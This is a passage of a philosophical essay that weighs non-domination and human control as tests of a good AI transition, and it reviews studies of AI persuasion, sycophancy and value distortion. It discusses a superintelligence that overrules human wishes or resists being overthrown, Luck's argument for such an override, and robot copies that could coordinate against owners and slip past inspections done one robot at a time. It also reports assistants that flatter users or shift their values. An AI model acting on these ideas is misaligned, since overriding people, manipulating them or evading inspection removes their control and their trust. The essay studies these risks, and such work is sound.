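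Some precautions would make the second possibility easier to notice. For twenty years after each revision, the country could publish results under both the old and new lists, so that anyone could see how much of an improvement came from the change in definition. It could also require more evidence for removing a good than for adding one. When feminists asked for protection from violence at home, they added a demand that existing societies failed to meet. A change deserves more suspicion if it lets a society pass without treating anyone differently. The committee could also reserve some seats for people who rarely use AI companions, and have advisers from rival developers argue against each proposal.

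These rules would sometimes delay a good change, and they would work only if someone could make the committee follow them. The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*. The criticism has some merit here, because if one company supplies the country's companions, its tutors and the committee's adviser, citizens may have every good on the list and still depend on that company to keep those goods.

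## Non-domination

People could have every good on a welfare list but keep them only as long as one company chose to supply them. Philosophers who value non-domination think this dependence is wrong in itself, even if the company never withdraws anything. By their standard, the AI transition went well if no government, company or AI system ended up with power over people that those people don't control.

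The idea comes from ancient Rome, where a slave lived at the will of a *dominus*, or master, and a free citizen did not. The philosopher Philip Pettit did most to revive it, in his 1997 book *Republicanism*, and philosophers call the resulting theory republican. His definition of domination has three parts, which Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies to AI. One agent dominates another to the extent that:

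1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect some of the choices open to the other.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) now holds that an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Replacing an option usually means attaching a penalty to it. Misrepresenting one can include manipulating how the person perceives or understands it. "Arbitrary" is harder to define, and Pettit has changed his account of it, but it roughly means that the powerful agent can interfere or not as it pleases.

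### The kindly master

Domination concerns the power an agent has over others, whether or not the agent uses it. Suppose a master is fond of his slave and lets him travel, marry and speak his mind as he likes. The slave is still dominated, because the master could withdraw his permission if his mood changed. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, make the same point about marriage in nineteenth-century Britain and America. A wife with a kind husband was better off than a wife with a cruel one, but the law gave both husbands the same power.

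A housing system that can evict any tenant at will is in the master's position even if it has never evicted one. An employer who could sack staff for their political opinions but lets them speak at election time is in the same position.

Interference without domination is also possible. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes someone who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over at once, he restricts the drinker's choice, but on terms the drinker set. Alice's first instruction to her diet assistant was much like this. If the assistant refused her a burger because she had told it to, and she could cancel the instruction at a day's notice, it could interfere with her dinner every evening without dominating her. It would dominate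 her if it refused because it had decided that burgers were bad for her and she had no way to overrule it, even though it was right.

Republicans don't object to every small power. Pettit concentrates on the "basic liberties", the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. His rough test is that people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other because of the other's power to interfere. A bus system would pass this "eyeball test" if it could only make a passenger five minutes late, but would fail if it could strand her whenever she criticised the council.

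### Coming to like prison

Pettit's argument from adaptation explains why a contented subject can still be unfree. He set it out in 2011, in an article on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had used it against Thomas Hobbes. It starts from the view that a person is free if nobody obstructs the option he prefers:

1. A prisoner wants to live outside, and the locked door stops him, so he is unfree.
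2. He trains himself to prefer his cell.
3. Nobody now obstructs the option he prefers.
4. So he has become free, although the door is still locked.

The conclusion is absurd, so freedom must require an open door whether or not the prisoner wants to walk through it.

Pettit then applies the same reasoning to the warder. If freedom required only that nobody actually closes any door, the prisoner could free himself by flattering the warder into leaving the door unlocked. His life would improve, but the warder could lock the door again tomorrow. People cannot make themselves free by "cozying up to the powerful", a phrase Simpson quotes from the article. Freedom therefore has to survive a change in the warder's wishes as well as in the prisoner's. Lovett and Pettit include both requirements in their account of protection, but they consider the one about the powerful agent's wishes more important.

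Non-domination deals with preference shaping more directly than any other standard. If welfare consists in satisfied desires, a family that has stopped wanting a dry flat loses nothing when the housing system withholds one. Under non-domination, what matters is the system's power to withhold the flat, which is the same whatever the family wants. Two transitions in which the system can evict anyone at will therefore get the same verdict, even if its tenants resent it in one and adore it in the other. The verdict is also the same if the tenants don't know about this power. Pettit points out that someone may learn only afterwards that another person had power over her, yet she was unfree the whole time. Critics of the system also don't have to claim that its tenants are fooled or unreasonable, because the tenants may have excellent reasons to be fond of it, just as a slave may have for being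 fond of a kindly master.

But the standard provides surprisingly few grounds for objecting to Alice's assistant. Nobody has taken salad off the menu or penalised her for ordering it, and she can switch the assistant off. If it told her that fried food was harmless, it misrepresented an option and so interfered with her choice. If it soothed her while leaving her as well informed as before, it did nothing on Pettit's list, because everything on the list changes the options or the person's understanding of them, not how much she cares about them. An AI system can therefore change people's attitudes a great deal without violating this standard, although it can't meet the standard by changing them.

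Non-domination also fails to cover some accidents. Pettit says an agent must know it has the means to interfere in order to dominate someone, because otherwise it couldn't use them. Suppose a company's news feed has become able to swing a town's elections, and nobody at the company has noticed. On Pettit's account, the company doesn't yet dominate the town, though the feed may already have changed what most voters want.

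The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions broader accounts of domination that would cover more of these cases. On these accounts, dominating power projects only the view of the world that most favours the powerful, and prevents others from seeing themselves or the world in their own way. Alice's assistant might well count as dominating her on such an account. But applying it would require someone to decide what Alice's own way of seeing things is after the assistant has spent months changing it.

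### Whether a friendly superintelligence would be a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligent AI have since asked how to make sure that it is friendly. Sparrow argues that solving this problem would not make the future acceptable, because a kind owner's pet is still a pet. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument in numbered premises, which amount to this:

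1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow spends most of his effort on premise 4, since a friendly system seems unlikely to do anything arbitrary. He argues that a system that interfered only when this was good for people would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. He sees some merit in the suggestion that the system could ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions. But he thinks a government is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can stop it when it fails to convince them, if necessary by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume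 that a superintelligent system could defeat any such attempt.

Sparrow argues that even if a superintelligence were guaranteed never to *want* to harm people, they would remain subject to its will, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that their freedom would be safe if its design made it unable to want to harm them. But he doubts that anyone could impose that limit on one, or that a machine with such a limit would be a genuine agent. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider doing AI research at all.

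Luck tests the argument by applying it to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God would be benevolent, but people could not control him, overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. His goodness prevents him from wanting to do evil, but few people think this makes him less of an agent, which casts doubt on Sparrow's point about machines with fixed motives. Anyone who would like such a God to exist therefore has to reject one of the premises of Sparrow's argument.

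Luck finds no difference between God and a superintelligence that would justify keeping premise 4 for machines alone. He instead gives up premise 1, replacing it with the claim that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing can dominate them for the right reasons. He calls this optimal freedom, as opposed to maximal freedom.

Luck supports the revision with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that transform them. Despite its efforts, the technologies gradually corrupt people's desires, and they plan to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future the system can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although humans have a master in it.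 He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't give children the care and intimacy they need without having some dominating power over them.

Luck is right that domination doesn't settle the matter. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. If premise 1 means only that freedom is worth something, Luck's two futures don't refute it, but Sparrow's conclusion doesn't follow until someone has weighed the loss of freedom against the benefits. If it means that freedom outweighs everything else, Sparrow's conclusion follows, but the two futures are a good reason to reject the premise.

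They are a weaker reason to accept a master. A republican can approve of stopping the attack, because basic liberties are choices that everyone can exercise at the same time, and destroying other civilisations isn't one of them. She objects only that nobody can check the system that stops it. Luck tells his readers that the system is right, but the people deciding whether to build one would not know this, and the people it overruled might find it hard to tell a wise system from a badly mistaken one. Parents are easier to accept as masters because courts and relatives can intervene, and because children grow up. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

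His futures do show why people might want a restraint that holds after their own desires have changed. Simpson's drinks cabinet suggests how they could have one without a master. People could agree in advance on what an AI system must stop them from doing, and on how much notice they would have to give to change the rule. This would work only if the system could not ignore the rule, and Sparrow argues that nobody could make sure of that with a superintelligence.

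### Tracking people's interests or answering to their control

Pettit (1997) calls power arbitrary if nothing forces the agent who holds it to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A law can therefore restrict citizens without dominating them, provided that lawmakers are forced to track the citizens' interests in this way.

Preference shaping is a problem here too, because the standard refers to interests "as those people judge them". Suppose a law requires a country's housing system to serve tenants' interests as the tenants see them. In the first year, tenants rank dryness first. The system's tutors and advisers talk a great deal about the charm of old buildings, and after ten years tenants rank dryness eighth. The system now allocates damp flats and still obeys the law. Its power isn't arbitrary by the 1997 account, but it meets that standard by changing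 tenants' preferences instead of treating them better.

Counting people's real interests instead would prevent this, but somebody would have to say what those interests are. For Pettit, an agent who imposes its own interpretation of a person's interests and treats hers as inferior is a clear example of a dominator. His 1997 book has another safeguard. People can effectively contest a decision if they find that it doesn't answer to their interests or ideas. Tenants who have come to love old buildings won't find this, so they would have no reason to contest the decision.

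By the time of *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit had replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". A power to interfere with a person doesn't dominate her if its holder can use it only on terms she imposes. Lovett and Pettit say that a person is free in a choice to the extent that no other agent has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily. A powerful agent's kindness doesn't count as control, because control has to come from outside that agent's own will.

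This prevents the housing system from passing by matching its tenants' new tastes, since what matters is whether the tenants can direct it. But it also makes non-domination a form of human control, and a more demanding one than the form defined at the start. It applies to each person, not just the population as a whole, so a majority that used the housing system to bully a minority would fail it. It also requires that control would survive if the system or its owners turned hostile. It still places no condition on where people's wishes come from, so tenants who could impose new terms tomorrow, but whom the system has taught not to want any, seem to pass. Pettit's version also drops the requirement, included in meaningful human control, that a system respond to human moral reasons.

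### People who have stopped contesting

A purely structural version of the standard would depend only on how power is distributed, not on what anyone wants. Relevant facts would include whether several unconnected companies run a country's housing, tutoring and benefits, and whether officials obey independent courts. This version fits republican theory quite well. Lovett and Pettit observe that the power to dominate usually rests on laws and customs that many people uphold. For example, Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of escaped slaves, helped maintain slavery, and employers who refused to hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands.

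Whether these structures protect people who no longer want to contest anything depends on what happens if a powerful agent ignores a court. Officials might force it to obey, or they might join it. In Pettit's theory, the last check on the state is the people's readiness to resist it by voting, protesting, disobeying or, in the end, rebelling. Lovett and Pettit say that people have this power only if everyone knows that someone who protested against an abuse could expect many others to back her. They add that this power may be missing from a democracy whose citizens are so "bought off" by bread and circuses that they would not care.

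Suppose a government would back down from cancelling an election if 20 per cent of adults were ready to protest. When AI companions arrive, 35 per cent are ready. Fifteen years later, the companions have made everybody content, and only 8 per cent are ready. The constitution hasn't changed and the courts are open, but the government can now cancel elections at will. By the republican standard, citizens have lost their freedom because they became content. Their contentment therefore makes the verdict worse under non-domination, although it would improve the verdict under ex post endorsement.

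The standard allows people to be satisfied. Citizens can be delighted with their housing system and still be ready to march if its owners stop obeying the courts. Contentment is harmful only if it makes them unwilling to do so. Pollsters would therefore learn more by asking people what they would do if the system broke its rules than by asking whether they like it. The answers would be imperfect evidence, since people often misjudge how brave they would be.

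The structural version does not cover some kinds of preference shaping. Thirty small rival companies could all sell diet assistants that soothe their users, because those assistants sell well. None of the companies would dominate anyone, yet the country might be full of people like final Alice who would still defend their elections vigorously.

Shaping people's attitudes can also change which liberties count as basic. Pettit says that basic liberties differ between societies as culture and technology change, and that courts have to keep interpreting them. At first they might include the right to have a human decide one's claim for benefits. If people came to prefer the AI system's decisions, judges might reasonably conclude that this right no longer mattered for flourishing. The system would still have at least as much power over claimants, but fewer people would count as unfree because that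 power would no longer affect a basic liberty.

### Whether anyone could be free in this sense

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible because the people who protect everyone from the state could attack anyone. The state protects individuals from one another, and the people stop the state from dominating them. To stop it, they need the power to act together. But they could also use that power against any one person, and nothing outside their own will restrains them.

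He supports this with the example of a slave who has three kind masters. Any two of them could overpower him together, but one alone would be too weak. Simpson thinks they dominate the slave, who lives as he likes only by their joint permission and would be wise to stay on good terms with them. Republicans might deny that the masters dominate him, because they have no plan to act together. But citizens usually have no plan for a revolution either, so by the same reasoning the people would have no real power over the state, and the state would dominate everybody.

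Simpson's real-life comparison is a Dalit man, a member of one of India's lowest-status groups, drawing water from a village well. Within living memory, upper-caste villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose that everyone in the village has since sincerely rejected the caste system. The man now draws water without thinking about danger, but he is protected only by his neighbours' convictions, which Pettit's theory doesn't count as protection against domination.

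Lovett and Pettit accept most of the steps in this argument but deny that every group that might act together already has the power to do so. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, but they would first need to know that they both wanted to, and to have an obvious plan for where and when to meet. Strangers normally have neither, and sounding out a neighbour about an assault is risky, so the neighbours don't dominate her. By contrast, white customers in a café in the segregated American South could dominate a black man who came in for coffee. If they all knew that the rest would support anyone who told him to leave, they had the power to eject him whether or not they used it.

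The reply works well for the park but is less convincing for the village, where neighbours have known each other all their lives and could agree on an attack in an evening. Lovett and Pettit say of a similar case that the danger comes from the probability that a group will *form* the ability to interfere, so people may have good reason for fear but are not yet dominated, though this distinction would hardly comfort the man at the well. Moen's *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* concludes that republican freedom may be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague for anyone to be sure.

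Their two conditions are useful for judging AI systems. Copies of a model can have similar aims because they share training, and they may be able to send one another a plan in seconds. A thousand household robots, each too weak to overpower its owner, might therefore have the power to act together much sooner than a thousand strangers would. An inspector who tested the robots one at a time could miss this.

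Simpson concludes more generally that freedom has to be compatible with living among people who could attack us but reliably choose not to, a restraint he calls civic virtue. If self-restraint can be enough for freedom, premise 4 of Sparrow's argument alone doesn't show that a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree, because its friendliness might be the right sort of restraint. But neighbours rely on one another's virtue, and each can call on others for help if one turns violent. Nobody could help people against a superintelligence that stopped being friendly.

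### Domination or inferiority

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have identified the wrong complaint against the kindly master. In his view, the clearest objection is that the master sets another person beneath him. Kolodny would replace non-domination with an ideal of non-subordination, under which nobody is another's inferior. A person can be inferior because someone has power over her, because she has less influence than others over third parties, or because people show her less regard than others without good reason.

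He also doubts that democracy can give citizens the control that republicans demand because, as Simpson reports his argument, an equal but tiny share in a joint decision doesn't give any individual control over it. In an electorate of 50 million, each voter has one fifty-millionth of the influence, and the state will act the same way whether or not she votes. Pettit answers that she can't demand more than an equal share, since she would then dominate everyone else, and that the people's readiness to resist supports her share. This shows why the arrangement is fair, but it is less clear that it gives *her* control. The objection would apply equally to a vote on how a national AI system should behave.

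On Kolodny's ideal, as Pettit describes it, only individual human beings can stand above or below one another in the relevant way, and ranking a person beneath a collective body would be a kind of category mistake. A superintelligent machine presumably could not stand above people in this way either. If so, Sparrow's comparison with pets misses the main problem, which would be ordinary people's position relative to whoever owned the machine. This problem may be closer to what worries many people about AI companies, and a success standard should probably cover it.

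Republicans have their own ways of dealing with power that lies in social arrangements rather than with a single master. In *Replies*, Kolodny discusses a critic's suggestion that Dorothea Gädeke's account of "systemic domination" can identify objectionable inequalities of power that his own account misses. He also welcomes another critic's proposal to change a society's material and symbolic frameworks so that they give nobody greater power, authority or unmerited regard than others. Republicans and those who share Kolodny's view could largely agree on this remedy, at least.

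The accounts differ in how easily an AI system could satisfy them by changing people's attitudes. As Pettit interprets Kolodny, one person's greater power subordinates another only if it registers with them, as when the stronger party uses the power or approves of having it, or the weaker party submits to it out of fear or gratitude. Pettit notes that either side may therefore be able to undo the subordination by changing its attitude. Suppose the housing system taught its tenants to regard its owners as ordinary neighbours, and the owners to stop thinking about their power. On this account, nobody would be anyone's inferior, but the owners could still evict everyone in the building.

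## How much AI systems change what people want

Alice's assistant, the housing system and the AI companions in the earlier examples all change people thoroughly. Real systems may not, and whether human control can be repaired as a test of success depends largely on how strongly they influence people.

If the influence is small and detectable, the repairs are workable. Inspectors can compare people who use an assistant with people who don't, limit how much it changes what users want, and rely on users to object while they still have most of their original concerns. If the influence is large and reaches everyone, no uninfluenced inspectors or comparison group remain. Finding that users and non-users want the same things could then mean either that AI has had no effect or that it has changed both groups.

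An influence can also be too small to detect and still matter. Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another. As a rule of thumb, an experiment comparing two equal groups needs about 16/*d*² people in each to have a good chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. That means 2,500 people per group for an effect of 0.08, and 40,000 per group for an effect of 0.02. Yet if every voter moved by 0.02 in the same direction, a referendum that would have been tied could split 50.8% to 49.2%.

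What an experiment measures also matters. A woman who talks to an AI system about battery farming may come to believe that the cages are smaller than she thought. Her attitude may change, so that she says in a survey that she supports a ban, or her behaviour may change, so that she buys different eggs that week. If she still cares about hens a year later, when she no longer discusses them with anyone, what she wants has changed in a lasting way. The argument against control is mainly about lasting changes, which researchers have measured least.

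### What people ask Claude to judge

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of ordinary use, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

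They use "values" to mean guiding principles that hold across many situations, not passing preferences. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She thinks the forest matters ecologically, but an AI assistant pressures her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. She has the facts right, but her judgment no longer reflects what she values.

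AI models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. A small model screened out conversations such as coding help, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard for such a short scale.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgments, this means how far a user hands moral questions to Claude. In mild cases, the user occasionally asks for its opinion but keeps the final say. In moderate cases, Claude becomes the arbiter of right and wrong, for instance by telling a user whether she is a good person. In severe cases, the user hands over moral judgment systematically. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

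| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 48,000 severe cases involving value judgments. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

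These figures count opportunities for influence, not influence itself. A man who asks his priest every week whether he has acted rightly would also score at least "moderate", though this might not harm his values. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who could easily mislead patients but mostly don't.

The potential for distortion seems to be growing. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and the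 researchers can't tell which.

### Regret as the sign of a bad change

Sharma and colleagues don't treat every change as a distortion. To find cases where the potential for distortion had been realized, they looked for signs in the conversation itself. Regret or resentment is an important sign for value judgments and actions, as when a user tells Claude that he should have listened to his own intuition. For beliefs, an important sign is that the user acted on a false understanding.

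Because the measure relies on regret, the researchers don't have to decide which values are good. They use the person's own reaction to distinguish legitimate development from distortion. If Claude persuades a father to spend more time with his children and he is glad of it, the measure doesn't flag the conversation. It does flag a conversation in which Claude drafts a message to his sister and he sends it, then complains that it didn't sound like him.

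By these signs, people had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations and had taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018 per cent. The researchers found no distorted value judgments, but they warn that this doesn't show there were none, for two reasons. The measure picks up regret only if the user expresses it in the same conversation, and someone who ends a marriage on Claude's advice and regrets it months later is unlikely to return to that chat to say so. People may also never notice what happened to them. The measure would miss Final Alice, who regrets nothing, and it generally works worst where preference shaping has been most complete.

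The definition compares a person's judgments with her values, so it also does not cover cases where an assistant changes her values and her judgments change to match. And regret can occur without distortion. The brother's message to his sister might have expressed exactly what he valued, and he might regret it only because she took it badly.

The results for beliefs suggest that a search for regret could miss many cases. Most users who had adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them expressed continued belief, not regret. The researchers could still identify these cases because they could judge whether a claim, such as that the police are secretly following someone, was probably true, but they had no similar check for values.

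Users' ratings follow the same pattern. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, for beliefs, value judgments and actions alike. Approval was below average where there were signs that a user had actually made a distorted value judgment or taken a distorted action, but it stayed above average where users had acted on distorted beliefs. The researchers used regret as one of the signs to pick out those conversations, and people who regret a conversation seldom give it a thumbs up, so the lower approval is less informative than it looks. The high ratings for distorted beliefs are more informative, since they show that approval after the fact can mislead when people don't know that anything has gone wrong.

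High ratings could also make the problem worse if developers train models on them. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to encourage an assistant to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how often the assistant did so. The preference model therefore didn't discourage this behaviour, but it also didn't reward it as strongly as users' own ratings seemed to.

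### Fourteen minutes of persuasion

Experiments, unlike transcripts, can show what people would have thought without the AI system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest set of experiments so far, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the experiments on attitudes, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

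The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had helped choose the proposals and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reasons to try hard. Some made a second attempt after coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
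|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly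 could not tell which claims were false.

The experiments measured attitudes to policies, which combine what people believe with what they want, so they can't show how much of the shift was a change in what people want. For example, someone who hears 37 claims about a housing policy may still want exactly what she wanted before, but have new beliefs about how to get it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour. They gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. That is a large difference, but it is easy to agree to give away pennies from an unexpected bonus.

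The follow-up is the most useful part for judging the transition. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments re-rated the proposals, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. People who had been asked to donate got another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither Claude nor the canvassers detectably affected what they gave. The researchers hadn't planned the follow-up, and not everyone replied, but neither problem easily explains such a steep decline.

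A single conversation has a small lasting effect, but people talk to assistants every day, and repeated conversations might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. As a rough model, suppose that each month a conversation adds *a* points and a fraction *f* of the accumulated effect fades. The total then levels off at *a*/*f*. If a sixth of the effect faded each month, 12.9 points would fall to about 2 in ten months, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found. At that rate, an assistant that added only 2 points a month would eventually keep its user 12 points from where she would otherwise be. Nobody has tested whether real conversations add up like this. If they do, the effect would also fade when the conversations stopped, so a town could detect it by switching the assistant off for a while.

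A much smaller experiment suggests that some effects don't fade for at least two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

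Among the 47 people who returned, ratings in the leniency cases fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. In the strictness cases, which covered 26 people, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings in the neutral cases barely changed.

The title overstates these findings. Teng and colleagues measured moral judgments about the same few cases people had just discussed, and a person can become more lenient towards the manager because she has thought of an excuse for him, without valuing fairness any less. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer twice, though the researchers report further checks that rule this out as the explanation. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that they were unaware of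 the influence, but this is weak evidence. Still, this is one of the few experiments to test moral judgments rather than political opinions, and it is worth repeating on a larger scale with a follow-up after a year.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Alice's assistant soothed her rather than arguing with her. This is closer to what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to affirm whatever users already think. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it. They also trusted that model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. People reported these intentions just after a conversation, so the results don't show a lasting change in what they want.

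Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged users' views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which a user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery is most likely to do harm in such cases.

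People with the sycophantic assistant came to want advice from it almost as much as from their friends and family. The gap between their preference for friends and family and their preference for the assistant was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral assistant. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with others, and the sycophantic assistant had no detectable effect on their intellectual humility or on whether they thought they were better than the average person.

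The effects are small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but whom someone wants to ask for advice is a real preference, and it affects what else influences her. Someone who stops asking her sister for advice loses a person who might have told her that she had changed. The researchers stopped measuring when the conversations ended, so nobody knows how long the preference lasted. The experiment also shows more about flattery than about using AI at all, because its main comparisons were between one assistant and another. The group without an assistant answered only the first and last surveys, and had no assigned assistant to compare with their friends.

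In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Offering people competing advisers may therefore protect them less than it seems to, because many will choose a sycophantic one.

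### Feeds that did and did not change opinions

Some of the best evidence that AI influence is weak comes from experiments on recommendation feeds, which have been in use much longer than chatbots. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two experiments that changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan and colleagues showed users less from sources that shared their politics, but the predicted decline in polarised and extreme attitudes did not occur. Guess and colleagues removed much of the content that other users had reshared, and also found no effect on polarised opinions. Bocconi University reports that in another study, run with Meta during the 2020 American election, turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

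These studies changed real feeds during ordinary use, so their results are harder to dismiss than laboratory results. The results support Farquhar and colleagues' suggestion that political beliefs are fairly stable.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which active American users of X were randomly assigned to a chronological feed or one ranked by the platform's algorithm. After seven weeks, people who had moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. But the algorithm had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between the parties.

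One of the researchers told PsyPost that the effects on opinions (0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations) are small by the usual standards, but that they appeared in only seven weeks, and people have used such feeds for years.

Turning the algorithm *off* didn't reverse the shift. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards, so part of its influence remained in the chronological feed. This could explain why the X and Facebook results differ. An experiment that switches off an algorithm people have used for years may find no change even if the algorithm did influence them, because the habits it created persist. For the same reason, switching off a town's assistant for a few months may not reveal how much it has influenced people.

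Other experiments have changed the ranking deliberately. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one in which researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down people's feeds. Hostility towards the other party rose or fell accordingly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Three of the ten outcomes the researchers had specified in advance changed significantly, including polarisation. Mental health and support for partisan violence did not.

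The feed experiments measured political attitudes and some behaviour, such as which accounts people follow. None of them shows a lasting change in what people fundamentally want from life. But they show that the same kind of system can have no detectable effect in one setting and a modest effect in another, so a single null result can't establish that AI influence is negligible.

### A study that would settle more

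No experiment has shown an AI system determining what a person wants the way Alice's assistant does. Most effects researchers have found are modest, and the largest ones faded. For now, this favours repairing human control over replacing it. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the experiments lasted a few months at most, tested a few opinions at a time, and studied people whose tastes and values had formed before they used an assistant, unlike those of a child who has had an AI tutor since the age of five.

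A better study would combine features that existing ones have separately:

1. **Assign places, not people.** If researchers gave assistants to half the people in a village, the other half would hear about everything at the pub. They could instead choose forty villages where few people use AI assistants yet, pick twenty at random to get them now, and offer them to the rest in five years.
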